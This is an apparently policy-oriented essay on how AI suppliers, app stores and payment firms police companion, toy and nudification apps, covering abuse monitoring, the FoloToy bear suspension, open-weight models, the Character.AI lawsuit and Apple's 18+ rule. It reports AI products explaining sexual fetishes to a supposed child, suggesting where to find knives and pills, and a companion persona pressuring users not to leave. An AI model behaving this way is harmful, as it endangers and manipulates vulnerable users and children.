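Suppliers now rely mainly on monitoring. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, its systems scan traffic for sexually explicit or dangerous material, and it keeps prompts, added context and replies for 55 days for this purpose. If a customer's project repeatedly looks suspicious, employees may review it. Google can then email the customer, limit or suspend its access or, as a last resort, end its access to Gemini and other Google services. The customer can appeal a suspension or termination.

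OpenAI can also act against one user without disconnecting the whole app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach to each request an identifier made by scrambling the user's name or email address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that if OpenAI suspects abuse, it can delay that user's replies while it runs more checks, and in clear cases it can block the user. But the identifiers are optional, and if Dovecote doesn't send them, OpenAI may be able to act only against Dovecote's own account.

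OpenAI reports and bans users responsible for child sexual abuse material on its own services. When the offender is a customer's user, OpenAI first tells the customer and gives it a chance to remove that person. OpenAI bans customers who "fail to remedy a persistent pattern of problematic behavior", according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

An identifier lets the supplier link two messages to the same person, but it doesn't reveal that person's age. The supplier also can't see the app's age check, its crisis notice, or the push notification that brought the user back at midnight. Anthropic leaves age verification to companies that serve minors. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* tells them they are "best positioned" to address the risks of their own products because they control the design and the user base. That reasoning is fair for age checks,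 but less convincing when the model itself misses a warning sign, such as a suicidal user giving away his dog.

Rare harms are also hard to find by scanning messages. Suppose companion apps send 10 million replies a day through one supplier, and one reply in 100,000 pressures a child not to leave. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Each day it produces

correct flags: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 90% = 90

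false alarms: about 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, so employees would have to read about 10,000 innocent and often intimate messages a day to find the 90 that matter. Counting flags by app works better, because an app whose persona pleads with users will produce far more than its share of flags. Anthropic does something similar for products that serve minors. It periodically audits the customers that offer these products and can suspend one whose violation rate stays high.

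A supplier could detect more problems by reading system prompts. Dovecote sends Wren's system prompt with every message, so the supplier receives the line about hating goodbyes thousands of times a day. Checking one system prompt per app takes much less work than checking every conversation, and it intrudes less on users as long as the supplier doesn't read the stored memories.

Large customers can sometimes avoid closer scrutiny by negotiating their own contracts. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* by default exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement from human review for at least one model, but not customers on standard terms, as Dovecote would be.

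### FoloToy's short suspension

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy is the best-documented case of a supplier cutting off a small company over an intimate product. The US PIRG Education Fund published its findings about FoloToy's Kumma bear on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended the company within days for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

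FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear explained sexual fetishes to a supposed child and then asked which would be the most fun to explore. FoloToy also offered a model from the French company Mistral. With the Mistral model, Kumma suggested where to find knives and pills and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting matches.

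FoloToy withdrew its toys for what it called a "full week" of review and testing, then put them back on sale before the end of the month. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirmed that customers could buy the Kumma bear again. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the website where owners choose its AI model. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access.

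The bear did much better when PIRG retested it, so the episode seems to have made it safer within weeks. No fine in the Italian or American cases was nearly that fast. Landymore thinks most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o. FoloToy said it had also strengthened its filters, and nobody outside the two companies can tell which change mattered more. If Landymore is right, OpenAI could have protected these children earlier by refusing to supply GPT-4o for toys.

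OpenAI acted after PIRG, a consumer group, published its findings, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged the bear first. PIRG obtained the toy and talked to it, which a supplier could also do. If a supplier had 1,000 customers selling companions and toys, one employee could spend an hour testing each customer's product in about half a working year.

The suspension was also weaker than it looked, because Kumma could run on Mistral's model and might have kept working without OpenAI's. And OpenAI hasn't published any conditions for FoloToy's return, so other toy makers can't learn from the case what they would have to fix.

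### When the weights are already downloaded

A company that loses its supplier can also switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can take away. In 2021 OpenAI cut off Project December, a site where people built personal chatbots, including one modeled on a user's dead fiancée. Its creator, the game designer Jason Rohrer, had refused to filter and monitor users' conversations. Rohrer kept the site going with weaker models, including the open-weight GPT-J.

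Open-weight models have improved enormously since then. Meta cannot monitor or disconnect a company that runs Llama on rented servers. It can end the license of a company that breaks its rules, and the company must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach and, if the company ignored the notice, sue it. Other suppliers have kept less control. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, neither of which restricts what people use the model for.

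A supplier that deletes its model can't recall the copies other people have made. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but others had already saved the model and uploaded it again.

This limits what strict policies can achieve. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats keeps them off Claude, but a company that wants to sell them can use an open-weight model, where no supplier is watching for children or suicidal users. Nudification services have even more reason to use one, since every commercial supplier in the table except Meta expressly forbids non-consensual intimate images. Supplier policing therefore works worst on the sellers most determined to cause harm, and best on a company like FoloToy, which wanted a better model and had a brand to protect.

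### Was Google a parts supplier?

OpenAI suspended FoloToy voluntarily. Suppliers would have a stronger reason to act if they were legally liable for harm their customers cause, and one family came close to establishing that liability. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024.

The claim against Google relied on an old rule about liability for component parts. A brake maker can be liable for a car crash if its brakes were defective, or if it took a substantial part in fitting sound brakes to the car and that work made the car dangerous. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. The founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google later provided the company with computing services. In August 2024 Google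 hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Google replied that it had not designed, built or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She found it plausible that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

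This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Garcia would still have had to prove hers at trial. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, counts these settlements among the events of Character.AI's last year before bankruptcy. The timing was fortunate for the families, because nine months later they would have had to seek a share of the company's remaining assets in bankruptcy court.

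Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Dovecote's supplier is in a very different position from Google because it sells the same API to everybody and has never met Wren's creators. A family would probably have to rely on the other half of the parts rule and show that the model itself was defective. The study by Mock and colleagues offers some support for that claim, since the models they tested missed or mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time. But a court would have to decide how often a general-purpose model may miss such signs before it counts as defective.

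The "substantial participation" test could discourage suppliers from doing safety work. A supplier that helps Dovecote test Wren, or adjusts the model for lonely users, participates more than one that only bills Dovecote each month and asks no questions. Unless courts or legislatures protect safety work, a cautious lawyer might advise the supplier not to get involved.

### Should suppliers pay for their customers' harms?

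The first argument for supplier liability is money. In the earlier example, a company with $5 million in assets had no financial reason to spend $200,000 to remove a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. If the law made its supplier pay whatever the company couldn't, the supplier's expected loss would be

1% × $95 million = $950,000 a year.

It would gain by paying for the precaution itself, or by refusing to serve the company until it had taken it.

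Suppliers also know more than any one customer. If a model misses the remark about the dog in Wren, it probably misses similar remarks in dozens of other apps, and only the supplier can notice the pattern. Suppliers have bargaining power too, because Dovecote can't ignore a condition in the contract for its model as easily as it can ignore advice from a charity.

In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues against holding developers responsible for what others do with their models. Howell compares this to holding a carmaker liable because somebody used its car to carry a suicide bomber. A carmaker facing that risk would sell only to buyers it could control by contract, and the public would lose many good uses along with the bad ones.

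The comparison suits a customer who turns a general model into a scam. It suits Wren less well, because a lonely man who confides in a companion is using the product as intended, much like a driver whose brakes failed. Howell's point about open-source software is harder to answer. A developer that gives its model away has no contract with most of its users, earns nothing from them to cover the risk and has no way to stop them, so full liability might end free releases.

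Suppliers that charge for access might also turn small companies away. Suppose Wren has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and the supplier would have to pay half. The supplier's expected cost from that harm is $50,000 a year. If Dovecote pays $20,000 a year for the API, the supplier loses money on average even if running the model costs nothing. It could raise the price to $70,000, but the average companion app outside the top tenth earns only about $60,000. A supplier that couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones would have good reason to reject them all, and the careful ones might move to open-weight models with no monitoring.

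The other danger is surveillance. A supplier liable for everything Wren says would want to store every conversation, to catch problems and to defend itself in court. It might stop offering zero data retention to companion companies. Two companies would then hold users' secrets, and hackers would have a second database to target.

A narrower rule would avoid some of this by making a supplier liable only if it knew that a customer was causing serious harm and kept selling to it anyway. OpenAI already treats child abuse material in roughly this way, and the FTC accepted a similar principle when it dropped the Rytr order. By itself, such a rule would encourage suppliers not to check what their customers do. A legislature could counter that by also requiring suppliers to test a sample of their riskiest customers' products.

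### Apple's 18+ rating

App stores, unlike model suppliers, have accounts that record the user's age. That age is usually accurate if a parent set up the child's phone, though children who sign up themselves can lie about it.

On November 2, 2026, Apple told developers that apps with romantic or sexual companions will need an age rating of at least 18+, the same as dating apps. According to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026), the rating applies even if romance is only a small part of the app. Developers have been able to file the new declarations since November 16 and must file them by January 12, 2027. Apple hasn't confirmed how it will rate Character.AI or Replika.

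The rule applies to large companies as well as small ones. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok, one of them with sexually explicit features. If Grok still offers characters like that in January, it seems Apple would have to rate the whole app 18+, even for people who use it only for tasks like spreadsheets.

The rule's main weakness is that Apple relies on what developers declare. Dovecote's company could describe Wren as a friend, even though Wren is "fond of" the user and hates goodbyes, and keep a lower rating until someone complained. Apple could check by sending Wren a few flirtatious messages, but it has not announced tests of this kind. The rule also doesn't cover companions that make children dependent on them without romance.

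A rating also doesn't change the product, so it can keep a 12-year-old with parental controls from downloading Wren but doesn't help a 40-year-old who talks to Wren for four hours a night. Apple's rating also applies only in its own store. Deepsee.io found that Google already rates many companion apps more loosely than Apple does. That gap will persist unless Google follows Apple.

### Removing nudification apps

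The best evidence about what happens when stores remove apps comes from nudification apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in pictures. It tested them on images of AI-generated women. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps and later restored two, after their developers submitted versions that addressed its concerns. Google suspended several but did not give CNBC a number.

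Two returns out of 28 is a low rate, but it would miss any app that came back under a new name. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded the removal of eight more apps from Apple's store and five from Google Play, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, describes the demands as cease-and-desist letters, which threaten legal action but don't have the force of a court order. It is unclear whether the 13 apps were new, had survived the January removals or had been renamed, but outsiders were still finding apps that the stores' reviewers had let through.

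The stores also make money from these apps. The Tech Transparency Project put the apps' lifetime revenue at $117 million. At the usual commissions of 15% to 30%, Apple and Google together would have earned about $18 million to $35 million. Only part of this money came from nudification, because many of the apps had innocent uses, such as swapping faces in videos. The sums are tiny for both companies, and bad publicity probably outweighs them, but neither company loses anything by being slow to look for these apps.

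The European Commission is trying to change that. On December 2, 2026, the day the EU's nudification ban took effect, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to these apps. The Commission asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fueling gender-based violence, and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

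The requests are not accusations, and the answers may take months. But the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum fine would cost Apple far more than it gains from its share of $117 million. It is sensible for the Commission to press four services that can't disappear, because a small nudification company risks a far smaller fine, and only if anyone can find it.

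### Websites and payment companies

Many nudification services never needed an app store. Clothoff and Undress.cc are websites, as are the 85 services Indicator studied. A companion company can also run entirely in a browser, and if Apple's 18+ rating keeps teenagers off its app, it has a reason to direct them to its website.

Websites still depend on other companies to find customers and stay online. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites it examined used hosting or content-delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Sites also rely on advertising, which helps explain why the Commission wrote to Meta. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded Indicator, estimated in early 2025 that a nudification service called Crush got about 90% of its visitors from Facebook and Instagram. That June, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind Crush, which had repeatedly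 evaded Meta's ad review.

Payment companies have the most direct power over a site that charges its users. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, lost its card processor, which objected to sexual AI images. That month Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. The ban removed a major source of tools for making fake nudes, but by July 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them.

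In August 2025, 47 attorneys general asked payment companies to do more to cut off sellers of non-consensual deepfakes. Card companies might also drop lawful businesses, because they earn little from them and want to avoid trouble. In July 2025, pressure from payment processors led the games site Itch.io to hide all its adult titles from search, including many that broke no law. A companion app for adults could lose its ability to take payments in the same way, and it would have no regulator to appeal to.

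Nudification sites can switch to cryptocurrency, but they lose customers who don't have any. Dovecote's company would find it harder to persuade lonely subscribers to pay that way. But few companion app users pay at all, so if a card company dropped Dovecote, most of the people talking to Wren would notice no difference until Dovecote's company ran out of money.
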